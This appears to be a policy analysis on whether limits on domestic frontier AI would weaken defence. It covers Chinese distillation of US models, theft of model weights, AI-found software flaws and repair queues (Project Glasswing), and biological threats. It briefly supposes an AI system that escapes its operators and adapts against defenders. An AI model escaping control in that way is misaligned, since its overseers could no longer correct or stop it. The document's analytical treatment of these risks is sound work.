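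SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the distillation campaign contributed to DeepSeek's V3 and R1. But most of the American models the agencies list, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the first versions of V3 and R1, so their outputs could only have gone into later versions. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure was for the original V3, to which only the older models on the list could have contributed.

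The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Sources disagree about how much Chinese AI progress depends on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale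 distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them gave a figure, and each side has an obvious interest in its answer.

Independent analysts are similarly divided. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. Toner (2026) adds that public information doesn't show how significant it is. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee the same month, said distillation did "not fully explain" Chinese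 progress.

### How much it improves a model

Researchers have measured how distillation affects small models, and the results vary widely. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares a small open model trained on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models with a copy trained only on questions and final answers. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) uses questions about medical codes to test a larger Alibaba model before and after training on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1.

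| Source | Test | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Distillation Game* | GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.4% | 52–55% |
| *The Distillation Game* | MATH, competition mathematics | 11.3% | 12–16% |
| *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal* | medical codes, direct question | 22.1% | 37.5% |
| *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal* | medical codes, prompt that guides the search | 40.4% | 44.7% |

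Part of the large gain on GSM8K probably came from learning how to set out an answer, since the untrained model scored under 1%. On harder mathematics the gain was only a few points. On the medical codes, a better prompt improved the original model more than distillation did. The distilled model also tended to imitate the language of correcting a mistake without learning to abandon a wrong answer.

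A more useful measure is how much computing power distillation saves. Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold saving across a broad range of skills, and doubts that it reaches tenfold. It bases this partly on Olmo 3, an open American model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Olmo 3's developers also used methods other than distillation, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound. The size of the distilled model also affects how well it performs. R1 scored 71.5% on graduate-level science questions. When DeepSeek distilled it into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

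Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* that Moonshot and MiniMax together took 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. He thinks that is enough to improve a model meaningfully, but he expects the much smaller amount DeepSeek took to have a negligible effect. He would not call distillation crucial for any of the three.

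His main reason is that developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train their best models. In this method, a model attempts problems whose solutions a computer can check, and learns from the attempts that succeed. The attempts have to be the model's own, so a rival's answers can't replace them. Copied answers help at an earlier stage, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn this way. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert writes that copying is most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, in which American models are far ahead. He also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3. He and the agencies could both be right if Moonshot collected Fable 5's answers but gained little from them.

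Chinese companies may not even need the head start that distillation gives them. Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that DeepSeek successfully trained one version of R1 without example solutions, though less efficiently. Beren also argues that American companies distil too, from human experts they pay to write out solutions, and that Chinese companies could hire their own experts.

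Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, which draws on visits to most of the leading Chinese developers, reports that China has no full-fledged industry selling expert training data. Independent developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil American models to fill that gap, while those inside large companies like ByteDance can use their parent company's data. The article predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, since a data industry is far easier to build than a chip industry. That seems right to me, but "temporary" could mean three months or two years, and the difference matters enormously for a policy meant to buy time.

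CNAS replies that if distillation were not worthwhile, these firms would be making "a remarkable strategic error". But resellers sell access to American models at a fraction of the official price, so distillation could be worth the money even if it saved only a little time.

### People, secrets and chips

Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Toner's centre, described China's wider effort to acquire AI technology to a congressional commission on 30 April 2026. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) divides that effort into expertise, hardware and models. Beijing has tempted researchers with recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program and coerced others. Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. For models, Lohn cites the distillation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported. Chip smuggling is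 a form of dependence on the United States, but a pause in training American models would not interrupt the smuggling.

Hiring can transfer a lot of knowledge because, as Toner notes, an algorithmic secret may fit in a single sentence, and researchers carry such secrets from one employer to the next. Higher pay currently draws researchers to America. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs, and that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. A long halt could reverse this flow, as Nora Belrose warned in 2023.

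Theft of a model's weights would be the most complete transfer, since the thief gets the finished model without paying for research or training. A leading model's file is probably several terabytes, which is awkward but possible to steal. None of the known cases Toner lists involved weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers. Only Ding's case has a clear link to China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that prosecutors said he had shared secrets with two Chinese companies. These cases show that American companies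 can lose secrets, but not how much Chinese models gained.

Lohn thinks China used to have limited motives to steal American models, but that those motives are growing. American companies, he says, race to build the most capable system, while Chinese companies try to reach the most users with cheap models that are good enough. But the best American models now give an advantage in hacking, and Anthropic did not put its Mythos model on general sale. If China wants to know what Mythos can do, Lohn said, it has to steal the model. Withholding a model therefore prevents distillation but makes theft more attractive.

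### What Chinese developers invented

Chinese developers also develop their own methods. DeepSeek devised MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to process text, and GRPO, a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning that grades each answer against other answers to the same question. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said her company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to focus on fundamental research and efficiency, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

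Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate invention from borrowing. A standard language model compares each new word with all the earlier ones, so its memory use grows with the text. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explains Moonshot's alternative, KDA, which adapts a published method called DeltaNet. DeltaNet keeps a running summary of the text, S, and corrects it at each step:

S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t (S_{t−1}k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ

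Here k_t is a label for the new item and v_t is the content to store under it. The bracketed term is the difference between what the summary holds under that label and what it should hold, and β_t sets the size of the correction. A later version let old content fade at a single rate. Moonshot then gave each channel of the summary its own rate, which is an original improvement to other people's open research. But Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude.

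Chinese chips reduce China's dependence on foreign technology less than they appear to. DeepSeek uses Huawei chips to answer users' queries with its V4 model, but according to Lawfare, most of Huawei's AI chips have historically come from factories in Taiwan, in violation of sanctions.

Ideas also flow from China to the United States. Open releases once mostly helped followers abroad, but Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so these releases increasingly help American developers. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used data generated by the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to begin one stage of training its Inkling model. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers build products on Chinese models. Most of this borrowing helps companies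 behind the frontier, though the leading companies can also learn from Chinese papers.

### Why nobody knows the share

The direct way to measure the effect of distillation would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American data. CNAS explains that no outsider can do this because the developer has the starting model and its private training data, the records of what it extracted are scattered among American providers, and the two training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even that experiment would not measure the effects of hiring, theft and published ideas.

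Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. That could be because those skills are easier to copy through distillation, or because developers chose to spend scarce computing power on skills that customers pay for. Tests for whether one model was distilled from another are more precise. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) detected R1's influence in all twelve models it tested that other developers had built on R1's distilled versions. But a test like this can identify the source model without showing how much the newer model gained from it.

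Li Gan inferred a diffusion share of 81%, but that estimate comes from a mathematical model. To get better data, researchers could repeat controlled distillation experiments at several model sizes, and American developers, cloud companies and resellers could pool their records of suspicious traffic. Restricted releases also provide a natural experiment. If Chinese models fell further behind only in the skills of the American models that Chinese developers could no longer query, that would be strong evidence of dependence.

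For now, the evidence indicates that foreign AI progress depends partly on the domestic frontier. Chinese developers use American outputs heavily and would probably slow down without new ones, but they have enough skill to keep going. *America First*, a newsletter post by mtslive, notes a tension between two claims that the same people sometimes make, that China copies American models and that it would overtake the United States if American progress slowed. The post suggests that slowing the release of American models might slow the rest of the world without a treaty, while American companies kept their lead through internal work.

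That would make the companies' security very important. Frontier work at home supports defensive AI, but it also produces the model outputs, methods and weights that foreign developers want. Some of the defensive work can leak too. Lohn warned that AI companies are tempting targets because they hold backlogs of thousands of unrepaired software flaws. He also warned that attackers can work out a flaw from its published repair and then attack anyone slow to install it. He urged Congress to demand assurances that AI developers can protect their technology before it gives them energy, water, financing or relief from regulation. Without that protection, public money spent on staying ahead would also help foreign developers build the models the country is trying to defend against.

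## Can AI built at home protect computer systems against AI built abroad?

Cybersecurity is the strongest case for defensive AI. A model that can find flaws in software can find them for the software's maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after its code. Once they fix a flaw, everyone who runs the software can install the fix, which costs almost nothing to copy.

This protection takes several steps. A leading developer trains a model that finds flaws earlier models missed, and lets defenders use it before anyone else. The defenders search important software with it, check which of the flaws are real, and tell the maintainers. The maintainers write repairs and users install them. Some months later a foreign developer has an equally capable model, but by then fewer flaws remain. If any step stalls, the foreign model will find the flaws that remain unrepaired, however long the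 lead was.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner named this period the adaptation buffer. She observes that training the best model of the day costs more each year, but that any fixed level of ability quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce. A skill that first needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. This falling cost matters for threats such as attacks on the power grid, which require a fixed level of skill. Keeping that skill from everyone permanently would mean monitoring ever smaller developers, with less and less success, so Toner would rather use the delay to prepare. Governments can lengthen the delay by slowing the spread of a dangerous skill, or by forecasting it sooner so that preparation starts earlier.

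This idea builds on *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which traces harm along a chain: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, and somebody uses it dangerously, causing a first harm and then a wider impact. Limits on AI act on the first two steps, while adaptation takes the AI as given and acts on the rest. For attacks on critical infrastructure, the paper's examples of adaptation include international agreements on prosecuting attackers, AI-enhanced defence, shared warnings, backup systems and plans for rapid repair. Of these, only AI-enhanced defence needs advanced AI. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup has some protection from any attacker, foreign or domestic, but the objection to domestic limits tends to treat a better model as a country's whole defence.

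### A worked example

Suppose the domestic lead is L months and writing a repair takes d months. Let h be the half-life of unrepaired systems, the time in which half of the systems that still lack a repair install it. When the foreign model arrives, the repair has been available for L − d months. The number of systems without it has halved (L − d)/h times, so the share still exposed is

2^(−(L−d)/h)

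If a repair takes one month to develop (d = 1) and installation then halves the number of exposed systems every two months (h = 2), a six-month lead leaves five months for installation, after which 18% of systems are still exposed. A three-month lead leaves two months, and 50% are still exposed. If the lead is no longer than d, there is no time to install the repair and every system is exposed.

Real-world values for d and h give slightly worse results. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on its programme for securing important software, gives two weeks as the average time to repair a serious flaw. The credit rating company Moody's found that flaws attackers already exploit take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The last column of the table uses two weeks for d and 87 days for h.

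| Lead | Exposed if d = 1 month, h = 2 months | Exposed if d = 2 weeks, h = 87 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 54% |
| 4 months | 35% | 42% |
| 6 months | 18% | 26% |
| 7 months | 13% | 20% |

Most 2026 estimates of the lead in cybersecurity fall between four and seven months, so on these assumptions between a fifth and two-fifths of systems would still be open to attack when the foreign model arrived.

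Faster installation can reduce the exposed share more than a longer lead can. With a lead of six months, cutting h from two months to one reduces the exposed share from 18% to 3%. If h stayed at two months, the lead would have to be eleven months to get the same result.

The formula is too optimistic. Some devices never get updates, so the exposed share levels off instead of shrinking towards zero. Developers also keep writing new code with new flaws. And an attacker targeting a particular organisation may need only one exposed system. If an organisation has 20 systems, and each independently has an 18% chance of lacking the repair, the chance that at least one lacks it is 98%.

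The formula counts all flaws equally, but Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, found that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset. Defenders who repair that subset first can therefore do better than the formula predicts.

The largest omission concerns flaws that nobody repairs, because the leader's model missed them or because the maintainers never got to them. Let c be the share of the flaws within the foreign model's reach that the leader found and the maintainers repaired. The exposed share is then

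1 − c(1 − 2^(−(L−d)/h))

If c is 0.4, with d = 1 and h = 2 as before, a six-month lead leaves 67% exposed and a three-month lead leaves 80%. Halving the lead reduces protection by 13 percentage points, compared with 32 if maintainers repaired everything. The protection a lead gives therefore depends heavily on c, and the best evidence about c comes from Anthropic's programme.

### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

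Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave about 50 partners access to the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

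In the first month the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, and several told Anthropic that they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. These results are impressive, but they come mostly from Anthropic and its partners. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't count the repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. Those repairs are probably the part of the programme that works best.

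Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the early totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
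| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Repairs as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The 12% is a poor guide to how many flaws maintainers will eventually repair, because many of the reports are recent. It is fairer to count only the flaws that maintainers had heard about by 22 May. Even if all 629 repairs were to flaws in that group, 61% of the group would still have had no known repair more than five months later. In that case, c would be about 0.4 at most, even if the models had found every flaw.

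The true repair rate for dangerous flaws is probably higher. By 22 May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 reported flaws that Anthropic counted as serious, or 14%, but only about 2% of the rest, so they were evidently repairing the worst first. Anthropic also thinks it undercounts repairs, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But the average repair time of two weeks leaves out the slowest cases, because it covers only flaws that have been repaired.

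VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses an even lower number, 217 repairs, and calls the result "a staggering failure". KIberblick traced the discrepancy to two ways of counting. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 findings as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the right one for judging how much safer the software is. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain some of its tone.

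VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that the flaws were never very dangerous. But a successful defence would also result in few attacks, so we can't tell from this number which explanation is right.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected in the programme's early months that Anthropic would not release details and expected people to trust it. The ledger now partly addresses that complaint. For each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the details. When Anthropic later reveals the flaw, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that the company hasn't changed them. The ledger has 7,349 entries, though, so outsiders still have nothing to check for about 30,000 candidates.

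### Where people are the bottleneck

The slow part of securing software is now the work that comes after a flaw is found, and people still do most of it. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding known flaws, the best models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

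The first queue is for checking, in which six outside security firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has not yet had the capacity to report some confirmed flaws. In October it put the pace at about 6,000 reviews in six months. At that rate, the remaining candidates would take more than two and a half years to review, even if the models found nothing new.

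Reports wait in a second queue for maintainers to handle them. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. In October Anthropic began offering *OSS Scanner*, which sends reports straight from the model, with no human review, to maintainers of projects that want them. This removes the first queue but leaves the review to maintainers, and Anthropic recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports.

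Daniel Stenberg's experience maintaining curl, a widely used data transfer tool, is one example of the extra work. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. The security firms confirmed a much higher share, 94.2%, but they count a flaw as real even if the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it, and they never saw most of the candidates. New flaws may also be unusually hard to find in curl, since many people have already searched it.

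Exaggerated severity ratings make the queue longer, because a maintainer who can't trust them has to read everything. According to an analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, and maintainers agreed with that rating for 51.3%. KIberblick runs its own, much smaller search, in which a person checks each finding and attaches a reproducible proof before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and says that maintainers have repaired 80% of them. The sample is tiny and KIberblick has an interest in the comparison, but the result fits the view that careful checking, which takes time, gets flaws repaired.

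The third delay is in installation. Anthropic warns that users may not widely install a released repair, and its dashboard does not measure installation. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, studied 1,732 flaws that the US government lists as exploited in real attacks. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 242 days, and 45% of the flaws took more than a year. Confirmation can come long after the first attack, so the true delays are probably shorter. Still, many attacks evidently use flaws that have been public for months. A frontier model that finds new flaws does not help against those attacks, because they succeed when nobody has installed an existing repair.

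### Can AI write the repairs?

If AI could not only find flaws but also check and repair them, the queues would shrink. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether AI could do this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*. Seven teams' systems had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

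The organisers planted 63 flaws and wrote most of them specially, so that no model could have seen them in training. A successful repair had to remove the flaw and keep the program working. It earned up to six points, compared with two for proving that a flaw existed, because a repair saves a developer more time. Later submissions earned fewer points, and a team lost part of its score if too many of its submissions were wrong.

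Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs, all for programs written in Java. CyberScoop reports that the systems repaired none of the six real flaws in programs written in C, an older language used for much of the software underneath operating systems and networks.

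These results are good evidence that machines can write repairs quickly and cheaply, but weaker evidence that maintainers can rely on those repairs. Most of the seven teams got more than three-quarters of their repairs right, but two got only 32% and 23% right. A maintainer still has to check whether each repair is correct. The planted flaws were also easier to score than real ones because the organisers knew where they were.

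The models available to defenders have improved much since that contest. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write repairs and to check new code before releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Companies that repair their own code move fastest, because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report first. Anthropic's business customers used its new security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release.

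### The same tools help attackers

Better AI makes flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find, so the balance between them depends mostly on the work that follows. Defenders have to confirm that a flaw is real, fix it without breaking anything, and get the fix installed everywhere. Attackers have to turn the flaw into something usable, but they don't have to wait for others to confirm it, since a false lead wastes only their own time, and they can target whoever is slowest to update.

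Defenders have advantages too. They can give a model the full source code and its tests before release, and one repair serves every user of a program. Anthropic expects defenders to win eventually, because developers will catch most flaws before releasing their software. It is more worried about the period before then, when models find flaws quickly but people are slow to repair them.

The mechanism also depends on different models finding the same flaws, because otherwise repairing what an American model had found would do nothing to stop a Chinese one. There is some evidence that they do. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November, which VulnCheck attributes partly to other people finding and fixing the same flaws first. In one case, VulnCheck notes, the security firm AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL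 well before Anthropic reported it. This overlap makes quick repairs more useful and delays more dangerous, because an attacker's model can find the same flaws while they wait to be fixed.

Lohn warned Congress that attackers can work out a flaw from its published repair. This is especially true of open-source software, where the repaired code is public. By convention, the industry waits about 45 days after a repair becomes available before publishing details of the flaw, so that users have time to update. But a quarter of the flaws in Heaton's sample had a confirmed attack within a week of publication or before it. With a half-life of 87 days, about 95% of systems would still lack a repair after a week. For those systems, publishing the repair increases the danger until they install it. The formula leaves out this added danger because it counts exposure only on the day the foreign model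 arrives.

A foreign model can exploit such delays without matching the leader's. The Washington Free Beacon reports that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight hacking program against Taiwanese government websites. For the skills that such programs already have, the adaptation buffer has ended and a new American model can't restore it, so only systems that owners have already secured are safer.

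Government evaluations measure AI's ability to attack computer systems much better than its ability to defend them. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Kimi K3 also occasionally completes a simulated network attack. It came out about three months after Glasswing began, and at that point most of the reported open-source flaws still had no known fix.

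None of this tests whether AI protects anyone, because the network that Kimi K3 attacked had no active defenders. A better experiment would put a stronger defending model against a weaker attacking model on the same network and vary the length of the defender's head start. The results would be direct evidence of how many months of lead a defender needs. For now, that number has to be estimated from formulas and the pace of repairs.

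Two OpenAI models succeeded against the Zero Energy network even though it was properly secured. Good security practice by today's standards may therefore fail against a foreign model that reaches the same level next year.

### Who gets the early access

Glasswing protects the organisations that Anthropic admits and the people who use the software those organisations repair. The first named partners were nearly all large American organisations. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health systems. It chose organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

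When access is limited, it is sensible to give it to suppliers with many customers. A small town's water utility doesn't need Mythos if the company that makes its control software has it, although the utility still has to install the update. Software that only one organisation uses, such as a national tax system, doesn't benefit unless its owner has access too.

Most countries depend on others for AI. Canada, where Michael Barrett asked about using AI for defence against rogue states, would rely mainly on American companies for the strongest models. In June, the US government used an export control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government that relies on American models can lose its defensive tools because of a decision in Washington, whatever its own rules on AI development are.

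Software repairs spread across borders more easily than access to the AI that finds the flaws. One flaw that Mythos Preview found, in a cryptography library called wolfSSL that is used on billions of devices, could have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The repair is available in every country, including China. The winning team in DARPA's contest combined Georgia Tech with Samsung and two South Korean universities, and all seven finalists agreed to release their systems publicly, so attackers can download them too.

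### How advanced a model do defenders need?

The objection to domestic limits is that only advanced AI built at home can defend against AI built abroad. Schneier flatly denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, a defender could do nearly as well with a model already on general sale, and limiting the next model would do little harm to defense.

Several results support his view. The firm Trail of Bits came second in DARPA's contest while avoiding the most powerful reasoning models, on the theory that cheaper ones suffice if engineers divide the work well. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gap between the teams' scores came from how reliably their systems kept running. Two strong teams fell behind after a project that needed about a terabyte of disk space, a problem unrelated to model capability. The tool that companies used to patch 2,100 flaws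 in three weeks ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model.

Mozilla's experience is the best evidence against him. Mozilla found ten times as many flaws with Mythos as it had with Opus 4.6 two versions of Firefox earlier, which is hard to explain if Mythos was no better. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but it had already removed the flaws that the older model could find. Anthropic takes the middle view that public models can find many flaws but miss the most sophisticated ones.

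Both sides may be right about different flaws. Defenders can clear most of the existing backlog of flaws with a model somewhat behind the frontier. But to find the flaws that next year's foreign model will find, they need a model at least that good before it arrives. Toner likewise thinks using frontier models to defend against weaker ones can work "to some extent in some cases", as one part of using the buffer well.

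Foreign open-weight models complicate the objection further, because defenders can download them too. A hospital's software supplier can use Kimi K3 to search its own code for flaws on the day the model is released, without anyone's permission. But the supplier gets no head start over attackers, so L in the formula is zero, and every flaw the new model can find is open on the first day. The advantage of a domestic frontier model is therefore extra time, which defenders gain only if they can use the model before attackers have anything similar.

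### What a domestic limit would change

Glasswing is itself a limit, because Anthropic created the head start for maintainers by keeping Mythos Preview off the market. Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Selling the model to everyone in April would have given attackers access at the same time as the maintainers. Contrary to the objection, a rule that delays public release but gives defenders early access could therefore strengthen cyber defence.

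A halt on training is harder to judge. At first it might do defenders little harm. They would keep their current models and a backlog of more than 31,000 unreviewed candidate flaws, and for several months they would need reviewers and maintainers more than a better model. Funding those people would probably improve security more than spending the same money on finding more flaws. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He is mainly concerned with AI alignment, but the reasoning applies at least as well to software repair, provided that foreign models don't close the gap in the meantime.

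A halt in domestic development would do more harm the longer it lasted. A better model might do the checking itself, or write repairs that maintainers could accept with little reading, and a halt would delay both. More seriously, foreign developers could eventually overtake the halted domestic models and be the first to find the next set of flaws. If they published their models' weights, defenders elsewhere would have the same models as attackers from the start. If a hostile government kept such a model to itself, defenders might learn about the flaws only when that government exploited them.

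## Does the same defence work against biological weapons, AI that escapes control, and hostile states?

Defensive AI works for software because a fix can be copied at almost no cost. A better model might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but someone would still have to test it, manufacture it and inject it into millions of people. An AI system that has escaped its operators can change its plans when defenders respond, and a hostile government can respond with military force. Against each of these threats, the value of a domestic lead depends on whether the better model supplies the defence, whether people can deploy it in the few months the lead lasts, and how much harm a single failure would cause.

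### Biological weapons

Amodei worries more about biological misuse of AI than any other kind, partly because it is so hard to defend against. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes his view that there is "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology". A pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organising huge numbers of people quickly. PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* makes the same point about viruses and vaccines.

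Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. US regulators authorised that vaccine on 18 December, and most people waited longer for a dose. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved two days out of more than eleven months. Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest.

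Nobody knows how long an attacker would need to design and make a pathogen, but this matters less than one might expect, because the attacker can prepare in secret. The defenders' clock starts when somebody notices the outbreak. If C₀ people have caught the disease by then, and the number doubles every g days, then after a delay of T days the total is

C = C₀ × 2^(T/g)

Suppose doctors notice the outbreak at 100 cases, cases double every five days, and a vaccine takes 100 days, a target that the G7 countries backed in 2021. If nobody did anything else in the meantime, about 105 million people would catch the disease. Saving two days would reduce that to 79 million. But if masks and clean air stretched the doubling time to ten days, only about 102,000 people would catch it in the same 100 days. (Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, so the formula exaggerates the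 differences.)

Slowing the spread of a disease does not require frontier AI. Masks and air filters work against airborne pathogens in general, including new ones, and a government can buy them now. Stockpiled drugs are a riskier purchase because they may not work against a disease the buyer didn't expect. Fitting filters in every school and office would take years, so the filters help only if the work starts long before an attack.

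Some defences work before anyone falls ill. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, lists this screening as a measure that needs no AI. Its protection depends on how many suppliers screen, since an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Screening software may also miss a redesigned sequence, and a strong AI model would help the defender catch it.

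The post rates biology as "strongly offense dominant" today, though it calls its ratings speculative. It says AI could help spot outbreaks and design vaccines and treatments. AI might also shorten testing. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass American or European regulators. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dosage in place of some experiments, and thinks that reforming approvals may help biodefence. A country with a six-month lead in AI would get little of this benefit if its regulator were unreformed.

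A lead probably helps most by giving warning, if the leading developer's tests show that a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. But an adaptation buffer of a few months, though long enough to patch a lot of software, is far too short to install air filters across a country.

### How much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory

How urgent this is depends on how much AI helps an attacker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of the question. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other half could use only the internet. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions,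 and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Together they resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), not a significant difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Hong and colleagues suspect that beginners often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

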